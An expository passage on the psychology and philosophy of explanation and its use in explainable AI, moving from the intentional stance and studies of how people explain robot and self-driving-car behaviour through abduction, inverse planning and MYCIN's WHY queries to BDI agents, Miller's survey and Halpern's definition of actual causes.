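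Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, propose a different scheme with seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions. Each category is both a kind of behaviour to explain and a kind of explanation. The kind of behaviour suggests to people which causes to consider. Malle's scheme has had more influence on research about robots, probably in part because he worked on robots himself.

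### The intentional stance

Dennett gave a philosophical account of the same habit, first in 1971 and at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

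Dennett's example is a computer that plays chess. Tracing its circuits to predict its next move would take far too long, and even its programmer may not know what the move will be. But an opponent can assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and therefore expect a good move. An engineer who knows that the delivery robot charges when its battery is below level 6 could use the design stance to predict that it will charge. A visitor who doesn't know the threshold could still predict this by reasoning that the robot is trying to deliver a parcel and has noticed that its battery is nearly empty.

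On one reading of Dennett, discussed by Datteri (2025), someone can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot to predict its behaviour without believing that it really has them. A sceptic and a believer who ascribe the same beliefs and desires will predict the same behaviour. Cognitive scientists have used similar ideas in Bayesian models of how people infer goals, and programmers have used them to build agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

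The stance is less convincing as a description of what ordinary people do, because it assumes the agent is rational. Datteri (2026) argues that people may well ascribe mental states to a robot and still expect it to act irrationally. For example, someone who says that a robot panics whenever its battery is less than full would expect it to charge needlessly, which a rational agent would avoid.

### Do people explain machines the same way?

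Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people would expect artificial agents to explain themselves as humans do. According to Miller, their reasoning was that people assign human-like traits to such agents. In 2019, de Graaf and Malle found that people used the same kinds of explanation for robot behaviour as for human behaviour, although in somewhat different proportions. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf conclude from this and similar work that robots should explain their intentional actions by reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires, and their accidents by mere causes.

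Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each participant saw a picture of one of three robots, ranging from a machine with a gripper to a close likeness of a woman, and explained ten of its actions. Most of the 1,800 explanations referred to mental capacities, above all perceiving, desiring and thinking. Few mentioned feelings or choices. The more human the robot looked, the more often people referred to mental capacities.

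The researchers defined mental capacities broadly, though. They counted "The fridge was empty" as perception, since the robot would have to perceive the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire. By that rule, "the battery was low" would also count as mental, although an engineer could give it as a purely mechanical explanation. The study is better evidence that people expect robots to mention their surroundings and purposes than that people think robots have minds.

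### Purpose and the self-driving car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also prefer explanations that mention a purpose. They made 14 short animated videos of traffic, each with one blue car whose actions needed explaining. In one, the car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians.

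In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven videos. Half of them learned that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car. After each video they answered four prompts:

- The descriptive prompt asked for the car's actions.
- The teleological prompt asked why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal".
- The mechanistic prompt asked how the situation influenced the car.
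- The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently.

Even when people only had to describe what the car did, 138 of 361 answers contained words that the researchers took as signs of purpose. The most common was some form of "wait to". This is weak evidence, because a car can wait for pedestrians to cross in the same sense that a lift waits for its doors to close.

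In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts. Each answer received five to seven ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, which the researchers averaged into a single quality score. Answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual one (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The prompts differed little in how much people thought the answers helped them judge when to trust the car.

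The main evidence for purpose comes from another measure, in which raters judged how far each answer addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted an answer's quality better than any other feature, whichever prompt had produced it. But 73% of the answers contained at least two kinds of explanation. For example, one of the best-rated answers to the mechanistic prompt, which scored 4.78 out of 5, described how the waiting pedestrians influenced the car, but also said that it stopped "allowing them to cross".

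The teleological prompt was itself contrastive, since it asked why the car did one thing rather than another, so the result does not show that people dislike contrastive explanations. The counterfactual prompt asked only for a different scenario, not an explanation, and told people that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives a cause, but "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" also reveals the purpose. They expected people to find the first kind, which their prompt requested, less satisfying.

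Whether the writer had believed a human or a computer was driving made no detectable difference to how good raters found the answers or how much purpose they saw in them. For both measures, the data favoured no difference by about 50 to 1. This indicates that the 54 writers explained the two kinds of driver in much the same way. The result is weaker evidence about listeners, because the questions in the second study always called the car self-driving. Listeners might still judge the same sentence differently if they thought it was about a person.

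### Is it wrong to say that the robot wanted to?

An explanation can satisfy people and still be false. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Sandis (2021) separates the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which somebody acts. Oversleeping may be why a student missed a lecture, but the student didn't miss it for that reason. Sandis holds that a robot's programming and surroundings explain what it does. On this view, "the robot charged because it wanted to deliver the parcel safely" may present a reason why the robot charged as a reason for which it acted.

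The objection is stronger for a learned policy than for a program that stores a goal and plans towards it. Training gave the delivery robot estimates of what each action is worth at each battery level, but no separate record of a wish to deliver parcels. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) describes a wider assumption behind much robotics research, that an agent encodes hidden internal states in its behaviour and an observer has to decode them. Heider's film fits this assumption because it had a message, but a robot's movements may not contain one.

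A defender of the intentional stance can reply that attributing purposes is justified because it lets us predict behaviour well, especially when circumstances change. As Gyevnar and colleagues put it, somebody who intends to drive home will still get home if the usual route is closed, because she will take another one. We could not predict that from a chain of mechanical causes that runs along the usual route.

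For the delivery robot, the reply is only partly right. Someone who thinks the robot wants to deliver the parcel without breaking down will correctly predict that it charges at level 3 and delivers at level 6. They may well get level 5 wrong, because a 0.1 chance of running out of battery sounds small. Now suppose the trip doubles in length, but the robot's state still includes only its battery level. At level 6 the robot will still set off, because its stored estimate for delivering at once is still 9.4. A robot that really wanted to avoid breakdowns, and knew about the longer trip, would charge first. Assuming this purpose predicts the robot's behaviour well only in conditions like those it learned in, at least until new trips correct its estimates.

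The experiments don't show how much this matters in practice. Gyevnar and colleagues measured whether people liked explanations, not whether mentioning a purpose helps anyone predict what a car will do. Thellman and de Graaf found that people can overestimate what a robot understands. They showed 155 people a video in which a man tried to deceive a robot by moving a ball while it was looking away. Nineteen per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the man was deceiving it, although robots of this kind arguably have no working model of other minds. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation.

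Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that after an accident, a company could use purpose language to describe the car's actions as if a person had taken them, and so draw attention away from the car's designers. It therefore seems reasonable to use words like "wanted" as shorthand for a prediction, provided that someone has tested the prediction by changing the circumstances. "It charges to avoid breaking down" would pass that test at levels 3 and 6 but fail it on the longer trip.

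### People are often wrong about their own reasons

Asking people why they acted removes less of this guesswork than one might hope. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements and choices.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. They accepted that people know a good deal about themselves,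 including what they are attending to and what they plan to do.

Critics accepted that people make such mistakes but questioned how much could be concluded from them. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the experiments compared groups, while each participant saw only one condition and so could not notice what made the difference. They also doubted that the shoppers should have reported position as the reason for their choice, since shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and come to prefer the last pair they examined.

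A shopper who said that her pair was the best knitted may have believed that and chosen it for that reason. Her belief was false, and she didn't know that the order of the stockings had led her to it. In Malle's framework, she could still be right about her reason but wrong about its causal history. The experiment doesn't show whether shoppers formed such beliefs before they chose or made them up afterwards.

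Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on when and how they are asked. People can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they do a task, but they are much less accurate when asked later why they did it, because they may have to infer the answer.

Later experiments support both sides. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer first helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Those participants noticed the swap in 80% of cases.

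## How people infer causes and choose which to mention

Somebody who sees the delivery robot turn towards its charger cannot see the cause and has to infer it. To explain the turn to a colleague, they also have to choose which causes to mention, because a full list would go back at least as far as the people who installed the charger.

### From surprise to hypothesis

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term, although he did not require the hypothesis to be the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema, which runs roughly as follows:

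1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For example, a bystander is surprised to see the robot head for the charger while carrying a parcel. A low battery would make this unsurprising, so the bystander has reason to suspect that the battery is low, but not yet to be sure. Peirce saw abduction as a way of forming hypotheses, which people then have to test. The bystander can test this one by checking whether the robot's display shows level 5 or less.

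Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody could get a new idea from this schema, because A already appears in the second line. The bystander must have thought of the battery before reasoning about it. Frankfurt also rejected the view that the schema describes how people decide which ideas are worth testing, because endlessly many hypotheses could account for any given fact and the schema would accept them all. One possible reply is that only a few would explain the fact satisfactorily.

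Harman (1965), in *La inferencia a la mejor explicación* (a Spanish translation of his English paper), made the comparison between rival hypotheses explicit. In what he called inference to the best explanation, a person concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. For example, a detective concludes that the butler did it because she thinks no other explanation of all the facts is plausible or simple enough.

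Harman thought people learn about other minds in the same way. If a man touches a hot stove and snatches his hand away, we infer that he is in pain, because pain best explains the movement. But if something else made him pull away, we don't know he is in pain, even if he is. Similarly, if a timer sent the robot to the charger, a bystander who inferred a low battery from its movements didn't know the battery was low, even if the bystander was right.

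Miller describes abduction as a four-step process in which a person observes an event, usually an unexpected one, generates one or more hypotheses about it, judges how plausible each one is, and selects the best. People may reason in a less orderly way. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, someone who sees footprints on a beach may think only of a walker. Harman held that a conclusion is justified only if the person rejects the rival hypotheses, but whether people consider any rivals is an empirical question.

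### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen raised the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989. People can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". He later restated the argument with three co-authors in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). The paper points out that the objection would apply even if the best of all possible explanations were generally true, because we would still need a reason to think that we had thought of that one.

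Suppose the robot with the nine o'clock timer goes to the charger at nine with its battery at level 6. A bystander thinks of two explanations, that the battery is low and that the robot has finished for the day. Both are false, so comparing them more carefully will not identify the true cause.

Adding "or neither" to the list guarantees that it contains the truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) objects that such a hypothesis usually makes no concrete predictions and will therefore rank very low as an explanation. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* makes a similar point with a householder who finds the lock broken and the valuables gone. "Somebody broke in" explains this better than "nobody broke in", which explains nothing. Almost any hypothesis would explain the evidence better than its own negation, so this comparison gives very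 little support to the hypothesis.

Other philosophers have changed the rule itself. Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed inferring the best explanation only if it is good enough. The bystander would still make the mistake under this rule, because a low battery is a good explanation of why a robot charges. Theo Kuipers proposed concluding only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rivals, which is safer but much less informative for the bystander.

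Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, requires people to have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations before they infer anything, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. This seems the most useful repair for explaining what machines do. A technician can find out everything that might send the robot to the charger, including the timer, but a passer-by cannot. The passer-by could still follow Peirce and treat the low battery as something to check.

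Psychologists have done little work on which rule people follow. Igor Douven and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence in 2018 that people use something like the "good enough" rule, at least in some contexts. Other experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate how likely a possible event is once they have thought of an explanation for it.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the inference from behaviour to goals into a calculation. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer does the reverse, using Bayes' rule:

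P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing the agent act. P(actions | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two probabilities for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

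Suppose a bystander initially thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the robot is delivering and a 0.2 chance that it is ending its shift. It then heads for the charger:

| Goal | Prior | Chance of heading for the charger | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivering | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57 |
| ending its shift | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43 |

Delivering is still the better guess, but the bystander should be much less confident of it. Seeing more of the robot's behaviour can change which guess is better. The robot might stay on the charger after the battery is full. If the chance of that is 0.1 for a robot with a delivery to make and 0.8 for one that has finished, seeing it stay lowers the probability of "delivering" to 0.024/0.168, or about 0.14.

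The middle column comes from what Baker and colleagues call the principle of rationality. Observers expect agents to plan approximately rationally for their goals, given what the agents believe about the world. The model expresses "approximately" with a formula for the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the action value for that goal, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is 1, a delivering robot has a 0.999 chance of charging at level 3, where charging has a value of 8 and delivering at once has a value of 1. At level 5, where the values are 8 and 7, the chance is only 0.73. The bystander's figure of 0.3 is lower than both because the bystander cannot see the battery and assumes it usually has enough charge for the trip. If the bystander learned that the battery was at level 3, the probability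 of "delivering" would rise from 0.57 to about 0.82.

To test the model, Baker and colleagues ran three experiments in which people watched animated agents move through simple mazes and inferred their goals. They compared people's answers with several versions of the model that made different assumptions about goals, such as whether an agent can change its goal on the way. The answers supported the idea that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and are flexible about what sort of goal they expect. An earlier version of the model, in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, also accounted for several inferences that babies make before they can talk.

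Inferring a goal is easier in a simple maze than in a building, because the maze has few possible goals and the observer is unlikely to miss the right one. If the observer does miss it, the bad lot problem returns, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list. After enough mornings, a bystander who doesn't know about the nine o'clock timer could become nearly certain that the robot goes to the charger to end its shift.

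### Why people prefer one cause to two

Inverse planning requires prior probabilities, but people often lack the statistics to estimate them and seem to use simplicity instead. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) ran four experiments that measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. In simulated medical diagnoses, for example, participants chose between one disease and a combination of two to explain a patient's symptoms. They did not favour the two-disease diagnosis until it was about four times as likely as the one-disease diagnosis.

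Suppose the robot sets off at level 6 and stops halfway with its status light off. A flat battery would explain both observations and has a probability of 0.02. Alternatively, the corridor may be blocked, which happens on one trip in five, and a loose connection may have put the light out, which also happens on one trip in five. If these are independent, the probability of both is 0.04. The explanation with two causes is twice as likely, but people like Lombrozo's participants would probably still blame the battery.

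A preference for simplicity is often reasonable, because two independent causes are usually less likely to occur together than either is to occur alone. It becomes a mistake when people keep relying on it despite having better information. The preference also depends on how causes and effects are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred simplicity most strongly when choosing between one cause and two to explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when the two causes worked jointly to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

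### Imagining the event without the cause

Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues used eye tracking to study how people decide whether one event caused another. As Miller describes it, people watched two balls collide, and one ball then went through a gate, just missed it or missed it by a long way. Their eyes traced the path the ball would have taken without the collision. Nothing was moving along that path, so this is good evidence that they were simulating the counterfactual.

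It is less clear that people can do the same for a robot's decisions. Most people know roughly how a ball rolls, but they would need to know the delivery robot's policy to imagine what it would have done at another battery level.

### Which true causes people mention

Even a perfect simulation would leave too many causes to mention. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discussed a train crash that would not have happened if the train had been slower or more lightly loaded, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains normally run at that speed with that load, people say that the bent rail caused the crash. In 1986, Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski built a psychological theory on this idea, proposing that people compare an event with the normal case and pick out whatever is abnormal. In effect, the normal case becomes the foil in Lipton's Difference Condition.

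*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) reports an experiment in which people used their knowledge of what is normal. Participants read that Ralph trips over Linda when they dance, that he nearly always has, that almost everyone else trips over her too, and that she trips over almost everyone else. They concluded that both Ralph and Linda were special in some way. Other participants read that Sally buys something at a supermarket, that she nearly always has, that almost everyone else does so there too, and that she also does so at other supermarkets. The pattern of information was the same, but they concluded that there was nothing special to explain.

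Abnormal events are also easier to mentally undo. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to complete an "if only" thought about a man's fatal accident on his way home. People tended to wish he had taken his normal route if he had taken an unusual one, but were less likely to wish for a different route if he had taken his normal one. Gary Wells and Igor Gavanski later found that the conditions people are most likely to undo are also those they are most likely to call causes.

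People also prefer to undo actions that somebody could control. In a story that Vittorio Girotto and colleagues used in 1991, a man gets home too late to save his wife after several delays. Most people undid his decision to stop at a bar rather than delays he could not have avoided. People tend to undo more recent events too. In 1990, Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram described a game in which two players each toss a coin and win only if the coins match. If the first coin lands heads and the second lands tails, people tend to undo the second toss and expect its player to feel more guilt, although both tosses contributed equally.

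These preferences help people decide what to mention, but they are poor measures of how much a cause mattered. An unusual route home need not be more dangerous than the usual one. A program that copied the preference for abnormal causes could easily mislead its users. If the robot carried a red parcel for the first time on the day it charged at level 3, the parcel's colour would be the most unusual thing about the trip but have nothing to do with the decision. The program should first check which conditions made a difference, then prefer the unusual ones among them.

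### Answering the person who asks

Hilton's conversational model starts from the idea that an explanation is an answer to somebody's question. It should therefore follow the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. Here they are with answers that break them, for a robot that charged at level 3 before a delivery:

| Maxim | A good answer is | An answer that breaks it |
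|---|---|---|
| Quality | true, or probably true | "It was ending its shift." |
| Quantity | informative | "The battery was low", to somebody who has just read the display |
| Relation | relevant | "Charging costs 2", to somebody who asks why it didn't charge after the trip instead |
| Manner | clear | "Q was higher for charging", to a customer |

Whether an explanation is informative or relevant depends on what the asker already knows. Hilton's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after launching in cold weather. "Because it was cold" doesn't help somebody who doesn't know that rubber seals closed the joints of the booster rockets and that rubber stiffens in the cold. An engineer who knows about the seals may need to hear only about the weather, while somebody who knows about the weather will learn more from hearing that the seals failed.

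Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first looks for the account that is most likely to be true, then picks the parts of it that suit the question and the listener. Hilton calls the second stage tuning.

A 1989 experiment by Hilton supports distinguishing an explanation's truth from its relevance. He used two stories from the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. In one, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on his workplace, where the cancer rate is nine times that of comparable factories. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and had a family history of lung cancer, they became less confident that the factory was to blame. In the other story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that this was a routine test in a watch factory, they still believed that the hammer had broken the watch, but they found that explanation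 less informative and less relevant than before, presumably because every watch in the test gets hit and most survive.

Other experiments suggest that people prefer to mention goals. In 1984, John Leddo and colleagues found that people thought "John was hungry" was more likely than "he had money in his pocket" to be part of the explanation for why he stopped at a restaurant. In Malle's framework, hunger is a reason and the money is an enabling factor. Hilton and a colleague found that the money seemed more informative and relevant once people already knew that John was hungry. Similarly, "the charger was free" is a poor answer for someone who doesn't know that the robot needed power, but it may be what a technician wants to know.

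People can show what they want explained by slightly changing the wording of a question. Ann McGill studied the difference Jones and Nisbett had proposed between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's. People usually talked about their room-mate when asked why the room-mate chose chemistry, but about chemistry when asked why they chose it themselves. The difference shrank considerably when the question made the focus explicit, as in "why did you in particular choose chemistry?"

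Grice's maxims can conflict. The explanation "something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true of the *Challenger* disaster but too vague to be useful. As the *New York Times* narrowed down the cause, each more precise explanation was more informative but also more likely to be wrong. The conversational model explains why people accept that risk, but not how much of it they should accept.

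A cause can be important even when an explanation leaves it out. Someone who asks why *Challenger* exploded on that launch, when earlier flights had not, should hear about the cold. But as Hilton points out, the engineers still had good reason to redesign the seals. Likewise, the battery may explain why the robot charged today but not yesterday, although a shorter route might do just as much to prevent the next delay.

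## From expert systems to the turn to social science, 1970s to 2019

Programmers tried to make machines answer why-questions decades before they drew on the psychology of explanation. The best-known early attempt was MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infectious diseases. An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to each case.

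### What MYCIN could answer

One MYCIN rule concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and tests negative on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory dye test. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how the program used such rules. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by trying the rules that could achieve it. These rules set further goals, such as finding out the organism's shape. When the program had no rule for something, it asked the doctor. It recorded every goal, the rules it tried and why any rule failed.

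This record let doctors question the program. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule it was trying to apply and the rule's goal, which was to find the organism's category. Typing WHY again brought up the next goal, which was to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see where a statement had come from, and MYCIN replied "You said so" if the doctor had supplied it.

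After a consultation, doctors could type questions in ordinary English, including questions about what MYCIN had not done. If a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and looked up why each had failed. In one printed example, the only such rule had failed because it required a round organism. The doctor then asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was round, and the program answered that it was definitely rod-shaped.

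Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not used a particular rule. In one example, using the rule would have been circular, because it required the identity of the organism, which MYCIN was still trying to determine. If a question rested on a mistake, such as asking why MYCIN had rejected *E. coli* when it had concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, the program explained its actual conclusion.

These questions name a foil, and "rod-shaped rather than round" comes close to a contrastive answer. But MYCIN explained only why it had rejected streptococcus, and did not compare this with the evidence for *E. coli*. Miller complains that few later programs work out the difference between fact and foil either. A program may accept a contrastive question but then give two complete explanations, leaving the user to compare them.

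### Why a trace of rules was not enough

William Clancey found out how little these explanations conveyed when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug collects in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason, because it didn't need the reason to give correct advice and nobody had stored it. Doctors, too, often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively.

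The order of MYCIN's questions caused a different problem. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the rule about alcoholism had a lower number, which depended on when someone had typed it in. But the order of conditions within a rule often reflected a medical strategy. One rule checked that the patient had meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial. The program had no record of which orderings were deliberate, so a student who wanted to learn how a doctor thinks could not tell which ones reflected medical strategy.

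A trace of rules is faithful because it shows the steps that produced the answer, but it doesn't explain why those steps are sensible. Suppose a programmer gives the delivery robot the rule "if the battery is below level 6, charge" because there is a 0.1 chance of a breakdown at level 5. A trace can include the rule but not that probability, because the robot doesn't store it.

Clancey's remedy was to store more information, including the justification for each rule and the strategy for using it. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) describes a prototype meant to fit its explanations to different users' needs.

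### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Its programmers write these in a readable form, so the agent can cite them much as people cite their reasons. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, apply Malle's framework to such agents. They note that the beliefs and goals behind an intention explain an action, but the intention alone does not, as in "she did x because she intended to do x".

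An agent can usually explain an action by citing any of several beliefs or goals. The delivery robot could cite its belief that the battery is low, its goal of keeping the battery charged, or its larger goal of delivering the parcel. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) compared four algorithms for selecting an explanation, using virtual characters from training exercises. They asked 20 trainees which explanations were most useful, and used the answers to discuss which type suits which conditions. The test was small, and it measured what trainees thought useful rather than what they learned.

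A later survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), found evidence that explanations with only one factor, such as a belief or goal, are often too short. People were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included what the agent valued. For the robot, that might be "it would rather arrive late than break down".

Programmers also used why-questions for debugging. Andrew Ko and Brad Myers had built Whyline, a debugging tool that let programmers select something a program did and ask why it happened, or ask why something else didn't. In one evaluation, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) proposed similar questions for agent programs, and *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) formally defined the questions and their answers.

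In the language that Winikoff uses, each plan has a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. When the event occurs, the agent takes the first plan whose condition it believes to be true. If that plan fails, it tries another. A programmer could write the delivery robot's plans like this:

1. When a parcel needs delivering and the battery is below level 6, charge and then drive to the office.
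2. When a parcel needs delivering, drive to the office.

A programmer can ask the agent why it did or did not do something, and why it did or did not believe something. Winikoff's basic principle for answering "why did you do this?" is to find an earlier point where the agent could have made a different choice that would have prevented the action. With its battery at level 3, the robot charged because it had a parcel to deliver and believed the battery was below level 6. At level 6, it drove straight off because it had a parcel to deliver and the condition for the charging plan was false. So even the answer to this plain question includes a plan that the robot did not use.

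An action usually follows from many such choice points. Winikoff's method gives the nearest one and lets the programmer keep asking "why?" about each answer, until the reply is "because that was the initial goal that you specified". This suits a programmer who is looking for a bug and is willing to ask several questions, but a customer waiting for a parcel probably wants one answer.

Ordinary users want to ask about foils too. Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that "why not?" questions were important to people using context-aware applications, which adapt to a user's surroundings. Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. Miller cites both studies as evidence that contrastive questions matter outside academia.

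### Researchers who explained to themselves

By 2017 explainable AI was a busy field again. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) criticized researchers in the field for building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would use them. They borrowed a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had described programmers in charge of design as inmates running the asylum. They argued that experts on a model are badly placed to judge what a lay person will find helpful.

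To test this, they looked at a reading list that researchers in the field had put together for a workshop on explainable AI. They judged 17 of its papers to be on topic. Eleven of these cited no experimental research on how people explain, and only one had an algorithm derived from such research. Fourteen of the papers could have included tests of their explanations on people, and four did.

Miller and colleagues called the scan illustrative. Its scoring was harsh on a paper by Ribeiro and colleagues about explaining classifiers, which got zero for its use of social science even though the team had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations. The low scores therefore show that researchers rarely read psychology, but not necessarily that they ignore users. The figure for testing is more worrying, because researchers can't know whether their intuitions about a good explanation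 are right until other people have tried it.

### Miller's survey

Miller addressed the problem more fully in a survey released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019. He went through more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and presented those he thought most current and relevant. He concentrated on everyday explanations of particular events and decisions, because he thought users lose trust when they can't understand something a system has just done. He left out most of the literature on causation and did not review existing explanation programs.

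Miller drew four main findings from this work. Three sum up research by Lipton, Hilton and others: explanations are contrastive, people select one or two causes in a biased way, and explaining is social. The fourth is that people find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities.

He worded this as "probabilities probably don't matter", though he accepts that an explanation should be true and likely. He means that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless they also hear what causes the pattern. If somebody wonders why the robot is charging, "the battery might run out on the way" is a better answer than "it charges before most trips". But for an agent that calculates with probabilities, a probability can be part of the cause. The robot charges at level 5 because it estimates the chance of a breakdown at 0.1, and it would deliver at once if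 that estimate were 0.02.

The survey described how people explain things, and Miller argued from this that programs should explain in a similar way. That inference is open to several objections, some of which come from the same research.

Tracing every cause of an event often takes too much computation, so Miller and colleagues suggest that a program could select causes as people do, by preferring abnormal, recent or controllable events, and never check the rest. Such a program would miss the second robot's nine o'clock timer, which is neither abnormal nor recent.

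People's judgement of explanations is not a safe guide either. Miller and colleagues report that people do not judge an explanation mainly by how likely its cause is to be true, citing the preference for simplicity that Lombrozo measured. They suggest that a simple explanation may be more useful if the main aim is to establish trust. Taken literally, this would reward the second robot for citing its battery instead of its timer as the cause.

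How much an explanation should include also depends on its audience. Everyday explanations leave out details that a casual user doesn't miss but that Clancey's students and Winikoff's programmers wanted. A researcher who builds an explanation for other researchers has made a mistake only if somebody else has to use it. Researchers can still learn from psychology how to present a cause, but not whether it is the right one. To determine that, Miller turned to a formal theory of causation.

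### Actual causes

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from other variables. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with the chosen value and recalculates the variables that depend on it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event on one particular occasion. Miller uses a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015. Here X stands for one variable or several, and x for the values they actually had. X = x is an actual cause of an event if:

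1. X did have the value x, and the event did happen.
2. There is another value, x′, such that the event would not have happened if X had been x′ and some set of other variables had kept their actual values. The set can be empty.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition lets us hold some facts fixed when we imagine X absent, so X can be a cause even if the event would have happened without it. Suppose a robot's low-battery alarm sends it to the charger, and a timer is set to do so at nine if the alarm has not. One morning the alarm goes off before nine, so the timer doesn't. Without the alarm, the robot would still have charged, because the timer would have sent it. But if we hold fixed that the timer didn't go off and imagine that the alarm didn't either, the robot doesn't charge, so the alarm was an actual cause.

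If the timer works independently and both go off together, neither is an actual cause by itself, because the other would have been enough. Together they are an actual cause, and Miller calls each a partial cause.

### A bee rather than a fly

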